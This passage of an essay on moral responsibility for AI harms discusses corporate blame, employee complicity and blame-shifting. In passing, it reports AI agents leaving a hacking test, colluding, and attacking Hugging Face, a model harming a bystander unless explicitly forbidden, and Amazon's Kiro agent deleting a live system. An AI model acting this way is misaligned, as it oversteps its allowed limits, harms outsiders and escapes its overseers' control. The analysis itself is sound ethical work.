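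Pettit worries that unless companies can be blamed, some harms will leave a "shortfall" of responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez rightly reply that a harm does not come with a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to receive. List agrees that even if blaming a company would make up the shortfall, that doesn't show the company is fit to be blamed.

Pettit also worries that people could set up companies to do wrong without anyone being to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that the founders would be to blame for doing so. Their answer covers deliberate schemes, but not a company that drifts into dangerous habits over ten years, under several sets of managers, which is probably how most large organizations come to do harm.

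### Companies without feelings

Amy Sepinwall objects to blaming a company because it cannot feel guilt, though individual employees may be ashamed. Blame is partly an attempt to make wrongdoers feel guilty about what they did, so she thinks it makes sense only toward beings with emotions.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that guilt matters because a person who feels it accepts that the wrong was theirs, tries to make amends, and is less likely to repeat it. A company's commitments can have the same effects, leading it to accept a finding of fault, compensate the victims, rewrite its procedures, and keep following them after press attention fades.

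Stephanie Collins points out that people do not blame robots, however well they function, and concludes that an agent can be blamed only if it is aware of its own wrongdoing. But companies, unlike robots, consist of people. In her view, when a member is aware of the company's wrongdoing from within their role, that awareness can count as the company's own.

The reply we need depends on the purpose of blame. Björnsson and Hess's reply is sufficient if blame is meant only to make wrongdoers understand and repair what they did. If blame must also make them suffer, only a view like Collins's is sufficient, and it is debatable whether an employee's bad conscience is also the company's.

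An apology is poor evidence of corporate guilt, because a company has commercial reasons to issue one. OpenAI admits very little fault in its carefully worded concession about hindsight. Costly changes that the company keeps without outside pressure would be stronger evidence.

### Who suffers and who escapes

Punishing a company may be unfair even if it deserves blame. Velasquez objects that the innocent suffer with the guilty. Bhargava and Velasquez give the example of a company's custodial staff, who probably had little to do with its wrongdoing. John Hasnas, whom they quote, accepts that the threat of corporate punishment makes managers more careful. But he compares corporate punishment to punishing a whole group for what some members did, which can also be effective and is still unjust.

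A company can be blamed without being punished. Hugging Face, for example, could ask OpenAI for an explanation, an apology and better safeguards, and demand all three without hurting OpenAI's cleaners. Punishing individuals also hurts innocent people, including their children, but most people see that as a reason to choose penalties carefully rather than a reason to blame nobody.

When making amends costs money, someone has to pay. Collins, writing about states, argues that the costs of an organization's duty should fall on its members, as far as possible, in a way that reflects why the organization has the duty. If a company owes compensation because its leaders rushed a test, their bonuses should be cut before anyone's wages. Fines are not automatically divided this way. They usually fall on shareholders, which Pettit partly welcomes because it gives shareholders a reason to watch the board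 more closely. That helps only if they have the power to act on what they see.

Velasquez also fears that blaming the company will let managers escape blame. This does happen, and Thompson had the same worry about blaming organizations. But neither French's nor Pettit's argument implies that only one party is to blame. List holds that members can be responsible for what their group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorized it, or designed the organization that did it. The company's blame is in addition to theirs, and someone who uses it as a substitute is making a mistake or has an interest in protecting the managers.

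In 2024 Australia's highest court ruled against both a college and Mr. Wills, who had been its acting chief executive for part of the period at issue. According to *High Court confirms officers' liability in corporate wrongdoing*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, the ruling shows that officers who involve themselves in a company's unconscionable conduct are liable too.

### Finding intentions in a company's systems

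The same case also matters for how the judges decided what the college had intended. Courts traditionally have to find a person whose state of mind counts as the company's. The usual reason, given in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, is that a corporation "can only think and act through human actors." This works for a family shop, but in a large company the knowledge may be spread so widely that no such person exists.

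The legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed an alternative called "systems intentionality," which holds that a company's systems, policies and regular practices reveal what it knows and intends. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares the company to a cook using a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper follows the instructions in the mistaken hope of ruining the cake.

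If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, there may have been a mistake. Bant would leave it to the cook to prove that, and would be less and less inclined to believe it if pancakes kept appearing and the recipe stayed the same. Applied to companies, her reasoning supports several inferences:

- A company knows the main features of its own systems, since otherwise they would work only by luck.
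- Steps that it leaves out, and default settings that it leaves in place, are evidence of what it wants.
- So is the way it responds when something goes wrong.

French similarly argued that an organization can take on blame for harm it caused by accident if it learns of the harm and then carries on as before.

Under Bant's theory, a practice counts even if no senior person approved it, whereas French's original theory depends on the official organization chart. This difference largely resolves Danley's objection.

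Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, explains how the reasoning worked against Captain Cook College, which offered government-funded online courses. Its recruiters earned commission, and some used pressure and offers of free laptops to sign up unsuitable students. The college had checks to catch such cases, and about half of the students withdrew before it could claim their fees. It then removed the checks. Its income from the scheme rose from A$326,125 in August 2015 to about A$18.9 million that December, while many students unknowingly took on large debts.

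The college said its enrollment process was imperfect but that it had not meant the recruiters to misbehave. On Bant's reasoning, the college had installed the checks because it knew about the danger, so removing them showed it was willing to profit from students who should never have enrolled. The High Court of Australia's judgment in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) likewise refers to safeguards against "known risks."

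Bant, who developed the model, calls the ruling groundbreaking. All seven judges found the college's conduct unconscionable, but the court as a whole did not adopt her model. Justice Gordon used it, writing that corporations "think" and act through systems, and Justice Edelman developed a related approach. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, reads two other judges as supporting this reasoning and argues that English courts have been moving in the same direction without saying so.

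Later rulings differ. A judge in the state of Victoria approved the model in April 2026 as a way to prove a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026). Two weeks later, a federal judge considered the Australian corporate regulator's argument that allegations about its own purposes had to name the people who held them. The judge did not relax the older rule, and found that the claim had named those people, according to Sprintlaw's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Palmer*.

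### When the system is an AI

Bant's approach is attractive for automated systems because it doesn't require finding a guilty employee behind each output. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, she applies it to Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government wrongly demanded money from people on welfare. Ministers and officials pleaded ignorance and error, but Bant finds that the scheme as a whole suggests a culpable organizational mindset that goes well beyond their individual failings.

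Bant reasons that a company must know the critical features of a system to use it successfully. This inference is much weaker for a model that learns than for Robodebt, which relied on a formula that people had chosen. A company can sell an AI model to millions of people without knowing much about what the model has learned.

The attack on Hugging Face is therefore not evidence that OpenAI wanted to hack anyone. The agents had left the test they were supposed to be taking, so in Bant's terms OpenAI could plausibly claim that the attack was a mistake. But the test was also a system, and people had designed it. The reduced safeguards, poor monitoring and July restart suggest that OpenAI was prepared to run dangerous agents under weak supervision, which points to negligence or recklessness.

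A company is easier to blame when it knows about a problem and carries on as before. If an agent earns a reward for breaking into a program, the scoring may have a flaw that nobody noticed. But if the company finds the flaw and keeps the scoring as it is, it has chosen to reward agents for breaking in. Likewise, the more often OpenAI lost control of agents and carried on testing in the same way, the harder it would be to call the next loss an accident.

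Not all of this carries over from law to morality. A court can reasonably presume that a company knew about its own systems and require it to prove otherwise, because the company has the documents. A company that loses because its records are missing may have to pay, but it does not deserve more blame than the facts support.

### Whether an AI system can bear blame

Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making," so she treats software as part of how a company acts. List disagrees, and thinks an AI system above a certain level of autonomy becomes an agent distinct from the people who made it, as grown children are distinct from their parents. He also suggests that companies are a kind of AI that runs on people and procedures rather than electronics. If a company can be a moral agent, he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be one.

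When List wrote this, around 2021, he thought existing systems fell well short. Today's language models can discuss right and wrong at length, and one of OpenAI's agents expressed doubts about the attack on Hugging Face. That may look like the ability to make moral judgments, but moral agency also requires the ability to respond to them. The agent continued despite its doubts. People also do things they believe are wrong, though, so continuing doesn't by itself show that the agent lacked this second ability.

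The British replay of Claude Mythos 5's attack is more informative, because the model responded far more to an explicit prohibition than to the reason behind it. The replay covers only one model in one situation, but if an agent harms a bystander unless someone has forbidden it, it is hard to argue that the agent responds to moral reasons.

List proposes allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. Until machines improve enough to meet this condition, their representatives must meet it. Otherwise, he warns, people could hand risky decisions to a machine and escape the consequences by blaming the algorithm.

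Bhargava and Velasquez reject the comparison between companies and machines. They argue that nearly every argument about corporate blame depends on the fact that a company consists of people and can act only through them. Holding a company responsible may give its members a reason to behave better, and may also hurt innocent members, but an AI system has no members to influence or hurt. They imagine a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist wrote it. The program would stay the same if the programmer stopped being racist, whereas a racist organization would change if all its members did. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open whether machines might be blameworthy for some other reason.

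The contrast is less clear than it was in 2019, because an AI system can now consist of many agents that influence one another, as the collusion among OpenAI's agents showed. List might consider such a system a group agent. But OpenAI's agents were copies of software, and even if they had formed a group with goals of its own, none of them could have felt guilty on its behalf, the way Collins thinks a company's staff can.

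Bhargava and Velasquez also ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a death, and whether someone should infect it with a virus as punishment. The same question applies to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could have punished the experimental model by deleting it, but OpenAI would have lost only a model it never planned to release, and Hugging Face would still have had no explanation of why the test restarted in July.

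## What falls on executives, engineers and other staff

Blaming OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face does not clear the employees who authorized or ran its tests. But most people at an AI company have much smaller roles, such as writing a piece of the training software or running the payroll, and the company would have built and tested the same model without them. Such an employee can accept that the company did wrong and still say that their own part made no difference.

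### "My part made no difference"

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this defense in 1984 with a thought experiment, retold in the New Statesman. Each of a thousand torturers used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If only noticeable effects count, none of the torturers does anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

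When several people's acts together cause harm, Parfit held that the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented it by all acting differently. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, the group is the two of them. The man would also have lived if both of them and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers, because a change in what the two shooters did would have been enough. In a large company, there may be many small groups that could each have prevented the harm, and the rule does not pick out one of them. *Participation and Collective Harm* calls the question of membership notoriously tricky and proposes a new account of who counts as a participant.

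In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) took the argument back. He now thought that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. Each torturer adds a little to the pain of each of a thousand people, which is a great deal of pain in total. If someone's act changes nothing because others have already done enough to cause the harm, blame depends on what that person intended and had reason to believe. Two strangers who happen to shoot the same man are both to blame, since each was trying to kill him. Parfit also held that only individuals can deserve blame, so he would have rejected List and Pettit's arguments for blaming companies.

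Parfit's later view is more useful for judging employees, because "no difference" can mean several things. An engineer who makes training slightly faster has a small effect, but it may reach millions of people. A tester who keeps quiet because executives would probably ignore her gives up a small chance of a large effect. Parfit had earlier pointed out that nuclear engineers should not ignore a one-in-a-million daily chance that any given component would cause a catastrophe, since a reactor has many components and runs for many days. The "no difference" defense works as stated only for people who had good reason to be certain that their act would change nothing, and few employees have such reason.

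Christopher Kutz thinks that even staff whose own work made no difference to the harm may share the blame. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer (2018), people must answer for a wrong that others commit if they intentionally took part in it, regardless of how much difference they made. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, a raid so large that one crew member more or less would not have changed the number of deaths. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* argues that there would still be something morally wrong with a crew member who said he didn't care what had happened because he had made no difference. Unlike someone who was at home in Iowa, he owes the dead regret and honest self-examination.

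Many people at OpenAI intended to take part in testing, though none intended to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI ran the test recklessly, those people took part in something reckless. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* widens Kutz's principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. The wider principle fits AI companies better because it covers employees who knew that the supervision was poor, even if they disliked it, and excludes those who did not know.

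Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, traces complicity to professional roles. A role can depend on the principles of the organization that created it. For example, if a company judges its evaluators by whether they finish before the release date, an evaluator can adopt the company's priorities by being good at the job.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects to relying on participation alone. She argues that any solution must first explain how a person's choice can matter to the outcome, and can then add other moral considerations. If she is right, "you are part of this" does not by itself give a payroll clerk a good reason to resign.

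### Measuring a contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how much an act contributed to an outcome by its "degree of responsibility". This equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Suppose 11 directors vote unanimously to release a model. If one of them had voted no, the release would still have gone ahead, 10–1. But if five of the others had already switched to no, the vote would have been 6–5, and that one director's switch would have stopped the release. So k, the number of other votes that must change before one director's vote is decisive, is 5, and each director's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote was 6–5, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of those six has a degree of 1.

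| Vote | Other votes that must change first (k) | Degree for each member of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |

These degrees add up to almost 2 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern's formula also gives a degree of 1/2 to each of the two factories that dumped 20 kilograms of pollutant apiece, whereas the stricter definition made neither responsible.

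The formula measures causal contribution, not blame. In the housing office example, any of the four careful employees could have saved the tenants' payments by acting differently, so each has a degree of 1, though none did anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

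Degree of responsibility is also a crude measure of power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If voters may split their votes, the second voter still has a degree of 1/2, because the first could have divided the 1,000 votes evenly and made the single vote decisive. Similarly, an executive and an engineer who could each have stopped a dangerous run would both have a degree of 1, although the executive could also have changed how the company conducted every other run.

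#### Adding knowledge and cost

Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad of ten marksmen to show how knowledge affects blame. One rifle has a live bullet and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. After they all shoot, the man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. It would be odd to blame only him, since they all took the same chance. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, and here it is 1/10 for each marksman.

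Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, go further by counting what it would have cost to act differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, Bob's choice made all the difference, but hardly anyone would blame him. Their formula is:

Blameworthiness = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

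The reduction is how much the better choice would have lowered the chance of harm. The extra cost includes effort, time, distress and danger. Whoever is judging the case chooses N, which must be larger than any possible cost. If N is large, cost excuses very little. If several better choices were available, the one with the highest result counts.

Suppose an on-call engineer knows that agents in a hacking test have reached the internet. She should think the chance of serious harm is 30% if the run continues and 5% if she stops it. Stopping it would take some effort and embarrass her, a burden we can rate at 2 on a scale where N is 10. Her blameworthiness for letting it continue is 0.25 × 8/10, or 0.20. A colleague who has seen only odd traffic on the internal network might reasonably put the chances at 6% and 1%, which gives a blameworthiness of 0.05 × 8/10, or 0.04. If the first engineer's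 boss had threatened to fire anyone who delayed a test, her burden might rise to 8, and her blameworthiness would fall to 0.25 × 2/10, or 0.05.

The exact figures mean little, since I could have produced others by choosing a different N.

The comparisons are more useful because they show why two people who made the same decision on the same day can deserve different amounts of blame, and why a manager who makes it hard for staff to stop a test takes on some of the blame that would otherwise fall on them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let the judge use the beliefs a person should have had. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug cannot escape blame by saying he thought it was safe, and neither can an engineer who saw an alarming log and asked nobody about it.

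#### When nobody can change the outcome alone

The formula works poorly for large groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too. No one's choice changes the chance of disaster much, so each is almost blameless under the formula, even though the fishermen as a group could easily have saved the fish.

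In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assess the group as a whole. Its blameworthiness depends on how far its members could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and on how hard coordinating would have been. For example, a group of fishermen is hardly to blame if no two of them speak the same language, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each person adds across all the groups they could join.

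In their example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. Five members vote no for reasons of their own, and the bill fails. One of the five believed that members could have swayed one another with a modest sacrifice, but that changing her own vote would require a large one. Her blameworthiness is about 0.073, and it rises to 0.120 if changing her vote would have required a quarter of that sacrifice. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have helped pressure the others. An employee who privately disapproves of a test but never looks for allies is in a similar position.

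This method assumes that the group's blame can be fully divided among its members, which is debatable. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern mention, thought that collective responsibility is sometimes like the flavor of a stew, which cannot be traced in fixed amounts to the ingredients. Dividing credit or blame into shares can also mislead people who are deciding what to do. Parfit imagined a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. A fifth person who joins them can claim a fifth of the rescue, or 20 lives, but would do more good by going elsewhere to save ten people who will otherwise die.

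### Comparing four employees

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that blame for contributing to someone else's wrong depends on four things: how bad the wrong was, how responsible the contributor was for their own act, how much the act contributed, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They avoid calculating shares of blame. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a person's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong; the size of the contribution depends on such things as how central it was, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person helped with the planning.

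Someone can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. For Lepora and Goodin, a complicit person need only have "a case to answer", and may turn out to have a perfectly good answer. Kutz, by contrast, requires intentional participation.

To use these factors, it is necessary to say what the wrong was. In a case like OpenAI's, it was not the attack, which no human chose. It was running dangerous agents with too little supervision. Suppose four people work at a company that does this:

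| Employee | How central was their part? | What did they know? | Did they share the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who overrules a warning about monitoring | Very: sets the schedule and budget for every test | That staff thought the monitoring was inadequate | Yes: chose speed over better supervision |
| On-call engineer who lets a run continue | Very, but only for that run | That agents were misbehaving, though perhaps not that they could reach the internet | Hardly: wanted to avoid a needless interruption |
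| Safety researcher who helps design the tests | Fairly: the company relies on this work | A lot about the models, perhaps little about the monitoring | Partly: wanted the tests but not the haste |
| Office worker who runs the payroll | Barely: had no influence over the tests | Only what colleagues and the news reported | Only in wanting the company to do well |

The executive bears the most blame. The executive chose to run the tests without better monitoring, and that choice was itself the wrong, so the executive is one of the main wrongdoers rather than an accomplice. The executive also had months to reconsider. A good reason for rejecting the warning, such as an independent review that found the monitoring adequate, would be a defense, but needing to meet a release date would not.

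The engineer may have had the best chance to prevent the harm, and could score as high as the executive on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But the engineer had less time and fewer facts, and had no part in planning the test. How much blame the engineer deserves depends largely on how easy it was to find out more. If one message to the evaluation team would have revealed that the agents were not supposed to be communicating, failing to send it was careless, though less serious than ignoring a written warning for months.

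Safety researchers are harder to judge, because the same work can both prevent harm and help a company take risks. A researcher who clearly reports that the monitoring is weak has probably done what the role required, but one who approves a test without asking who will monitor it has not. Working in safety is no defense, and may even make the researcher more to blame, since colleagues tend to assume that someone in safety has checked.

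The office worker bears little blame. The company could not operate without a payroll, but the same is true of its electricity supply. If the worker learns that the company is endangering people, they have some reason to ask questions and perhaps to look for another job. Staying silent is a small failing, and it would be unfair to treat it as taking part in the attack.

### Whether to work at an AI company at all

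Some critics think staff can be to blame simply for taking the job. In a 2025 post about his decision to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that the company was doing more harm than good. He argued that working there could still be right, while granting that some of the ethics "can get complicated". One critic replied that he had ignored the obvious alternative of opposing such companies, for instance by working toward an international treaty to restrain them. Another criticism was that researchers who worry about AI may all talk themselves into similar reasons for joining the companies they fear.

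Lepora and Goodin allow that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Carlsmith's critic disputes that this condition is met. Someone who could do as much good at a university or a government institute cannot use this defense for joining a company they believe is acting wrongly.

In guidance updated in 2024, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours counts some jobs at AI companies among the best for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, including research on controlling AI systems and protecting them from theft. But it warns that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous technology, and it generally advises people to avoid work whose main effect is to do so. It gives little weight to the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. It adds that colleagues' opinions and high pay can make it harder to see the risks clearly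 or to leave.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk discuss such questions, argues that software engineers should never work at AI companies. Its reason is that these companies quickly turn safety research into better products. For example, a training method that uses human feedback to make models behave better also made chatbots easier to sell. This is a good reason to ask what a company will do with a given piece of research, but it does not show that all such research does more harm than good.

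In another online debate, some participants accused AI companies' staff of something close to negligence, arguing that these employees are clever, have heard the warnings, and often work for chief executives who have acknowledged the dangers. An Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable agreed that the charge of negligence or willful ignorance was reasonable and could be serious, but he objected to calling the staff evil. He thought his own work probably reduced the danger, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a "horrible mistake".

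That admission matters because Guerrero argues that people can be to blame for going ahead with an act they know might do serious harm. But if the employee's overall judgment is right, leaving could do serious harm too, so the risk alone does not settle what he should do. Negligence requires a failure of care, such as refusing to read the opposing arguments or never asking what would change one's mind, and disagreeing with the critics is not enough. The accusation is therefore plausible against some employees, but nobody can establish it from a job title alone.

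### When to object, refuse, resign or speak out

Employees have several ways to avoid contributing to a wrong. How much evidence they need before using one depends largely on how much it would burden or harm them and others.

Objecting usually takes little effort, so even a modest worry can require it. The objection has to reach someone who can act on it. Two OpenAI employees did this when they wrote to top executives about monitoring months before the attack, and that greatly reduces any blame they might bear. The team that saw agents on the internet in May had an even stronger reason to tell whoever ran the tests. If its members told nobody outside the team, they left others to make decisions without a crucial fact.

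An employee should refuse a task when doing it would itself be wrong. Someone asked to restart a test of AI agents after they caused a security incident could reasonably refuse until a colleague explained how it had happened, because nobody would yet know enough to rule out another. Refusing is harder when the employee may lose the job. *What is complicity?* compares a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint with an engineer who helps to build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her. Both are complicit, but coercion clears the teller of blame. The threat of dismissal is a weaker excuse, and how much weaker depends on the employee's circumstances. An engineer with several job offers can refuse more easily than one whose visa depends on the employer.

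Resigning makes sense when a job requires someone to keep contributing to a serious wrong and objections have failed. But it can also do harm. For example, the next test may be more dangerous if the only person who reads the monitoring reports has left. People who stay to prevent such harm should be able to point to something they have prevented or changed, because otherwise "I can do more good from the inside" is an easy excuse for keeping a well-paid job. Resigning also doesn't cancel blame for what a person did before.

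Speaking publicly is justified when the danger is serious, people inside have failed to act, and outsiders could do something about it. An employee may get only one chance to speak out, since a company can cut off a known whistleblower's access to sensitive work even where the law prevents dismissal. An employee who waits for perfect evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. But revealing security weaknesses can help attackers, so it is often better to go to a regulator than to publish everything.

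Companies influence how much courage all this takes. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees who wrote the open letter about its safety, their colleagues may have concluded that criticism is risky. Executives who create that fear have a weaker excuse if they later say nobody told them about a problem.

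Employees take less personal risk when they object together. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses to run an unsupervised test, but would struggle to replace the whole evaluation team. An employee with a worry therefore has a reason to find out whether colleagues share it, and has a weaker excuse for staying silent once they know that others do.

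## How blame is moved onto operators, users and machines

When an AI system causes harm, the company behind it can usually point to a cause closer to the event than its own decisions, such as an operator who wasn't watching, a customer who broke the rules, or a system that did something nobody had asked it to do. These causes are often real, but citing them shifts blame when people treat the nearest cause as the whole explanation and stop asking who made the harm likely.

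### The operator

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked up about a second before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had looked down at work messages.

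The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the software was driving.

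Uber was therefore relying on Vasquez to prevent a collision that the software could not. A few months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Safety researchers call this automation complacency, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little about it.

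The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's light oversight of automated-vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The criminal case was much narrower, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, so one from another Arizona county took the case and, in March 2019, found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

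The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. One of her main cases, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had to take over, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude. They lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' mistakes, although automation had contributed to them.

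Vasquez fits the definition only in part. The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least soften the impact. Watching the road was Vasquez's job, she could have done it, and she must have known why it mattered, so she seems to meet all the conditions of blame. But she had no control over the things that made a moment's inattention so dangerous, such as the disabled brakes and the empty seat beside her. Uber's managers did, and they had less reason to be surprised by a lapse, because over thousands of hours of uneventful driving some operator was bound to look away. The Information reported that December that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, had emailed executives days before the crash to say that the cars kept getting into accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained.

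The prosecutor who declined to charge Uber saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but Uber could still bear serious moral blame. The decision may also reflect the kind of evidence available. A camera inside the car had recorded Vasquez looking down. The decision to remove the second operator was probably made by several people and left no such vivid record.

Companies that use AI often promise that a human will approve whatever the system does. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that such promises frequently work as liability shields because they give the company both a legal defense and somebody to blame. They say approval is meaningful only if the human has enough information about the proposed action, enough time to judge it, and a power to refuse that is built into the system. Vasquez could always brake, but the car gave her no useful warning,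 and by the time the software recognized an emergency she could do almost nothing.

Their more recent example is a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Amazon had assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a fault in a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro deleted the live system and began to rebuild it. Amazon blamed "user error", saying that an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, so Amazon was right about that, and Medsker and Virmani go too far when they reply that no human could have prevented it. But calling it "user error" doesn't explain who set the permissions, or why Amazon required two people to approve such changes by human engineers but had never extended that rule to agents.

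### The user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The parents also say in their complaint that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations and used it against people seeking copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

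In its court response that November, OpenAI denied having caused the death and attributed any harm at least partly to how Raine had used ChatGPT. It called his use unauthorized, unintended, improper and "unforeseeable", according to Futurism, which quotes the filing. OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Its lawyers also said that the model had pointed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively from the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, PC Gamer reported, so the public cannot check either side's account against them.

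The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The family says the decisive choice came earlier, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in what Edelson describes as a rush to win the AI race.

"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in OpenAI's list. A company that bans a use and builds filters against it has foreseen that some people will attempt it. A pool owner who puts up a sign forbidding unsupervised children but leaves the gate open can't claim to be surprised when a child ignores the sign, because the owner put it up knowing about the danger. Breaking a rule is also a poor measure of blame when the rule exists partly to protect the person who broke it, and that person is a teenager in crisis, who may be less able than almost anyone else to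 follow it.

The 100 referrals are harder to assess. If OpenAI's count is right, it had taken some care, and offering help is better than ignoring the danger. But after dozens of referrals have failed, the system needs a stronger response. Ending the conversation isn't obviously safe, because it might leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Whether OpenAI was negligent therefore depends on what it knew about such cases, which alternatives it had considered, and why it made the choices it did.

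Misuse is sometimes a good defense. If an adult spends weeks tricking a chatbot into helping with a fraud that its developer had worked hard to prevent, most of the blame belongs to the adult. The Raine case is different because the person accused of misuse was also the victim, and the product's ordinary users include many unhappy teenagers.

No court has yet decided which side is right. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with about a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits, which are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law, while the families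 argue that OpenAI's design choices made ChatGPT a defective product.

### The machine

The chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it was not responsible. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. Few companies now make that argument in court, but everyday language can also shift blame onto a machine without anyone having to defend the claim.

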